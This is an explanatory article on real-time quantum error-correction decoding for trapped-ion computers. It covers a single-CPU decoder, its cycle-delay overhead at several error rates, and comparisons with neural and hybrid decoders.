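Decoders for trapped-ion machines have so much time that an ordinary processor may be enough. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse, 2026) simulated a machine designed by the researchers' company, IonQ, with up to 408 logical qubits and 11,680 physical ones. Twelve cores of a laptop processor decoded everything, including logical measurements and the magic-state factories. The decoder keeps several candidate explanations and refines them with belief propagation. When the decoder falls behind, the machine runs extra cycles while it waits. The table shows how much these cycles add to two of the computations.

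| Error rate of two-qubit gates | 102 logical qubits, 1 ms cycles | 408 logical qubits, 5 ms cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| 0.03% | 3.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.05% | 11.5% | 0.72% |

The machine's design makes decoding easier because logical measurements leave the code's checks unchanged, and each new error they can cause triggers the same events as an error the decoder already accounts for. The software only has to update some probabilities. A network like Cascade, which takes no probabilities as input, would need some other signal that a logical measurement is taking place.

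Ye and colleagues' results weaken the case for using a neural decoder on an ion trap for speed alone, though they don't claim that neural decoders are unnecessary. Their results may not hold for noisier machines, because they tested only error rates from 0.01% to 0.05%, below the 0.1% typical of today's best hardware. With 1-millisecond cycles, the delay grew nearly 50-fold as the error rate rose fivefold. They also didn't compare their decoder's accuracy with Cascade's, and if Cascade is more accurate, it could still allow smaller codes.

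Slow hardware can also gain accuracy without a neural network. In *Probing the real-time decoding accuracy bounds in trapped ion architectures*, a fast decoder handles every stretch of cycles and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower decoder such as Tesseract. At p = 0.2%, this reduced logical errors by more than a factor of 1,000 compared with BP-LSD alone. Lavasani and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Helios, in which a neural network decodes the easy syndromes and an algorithmic decoder handles the rest.
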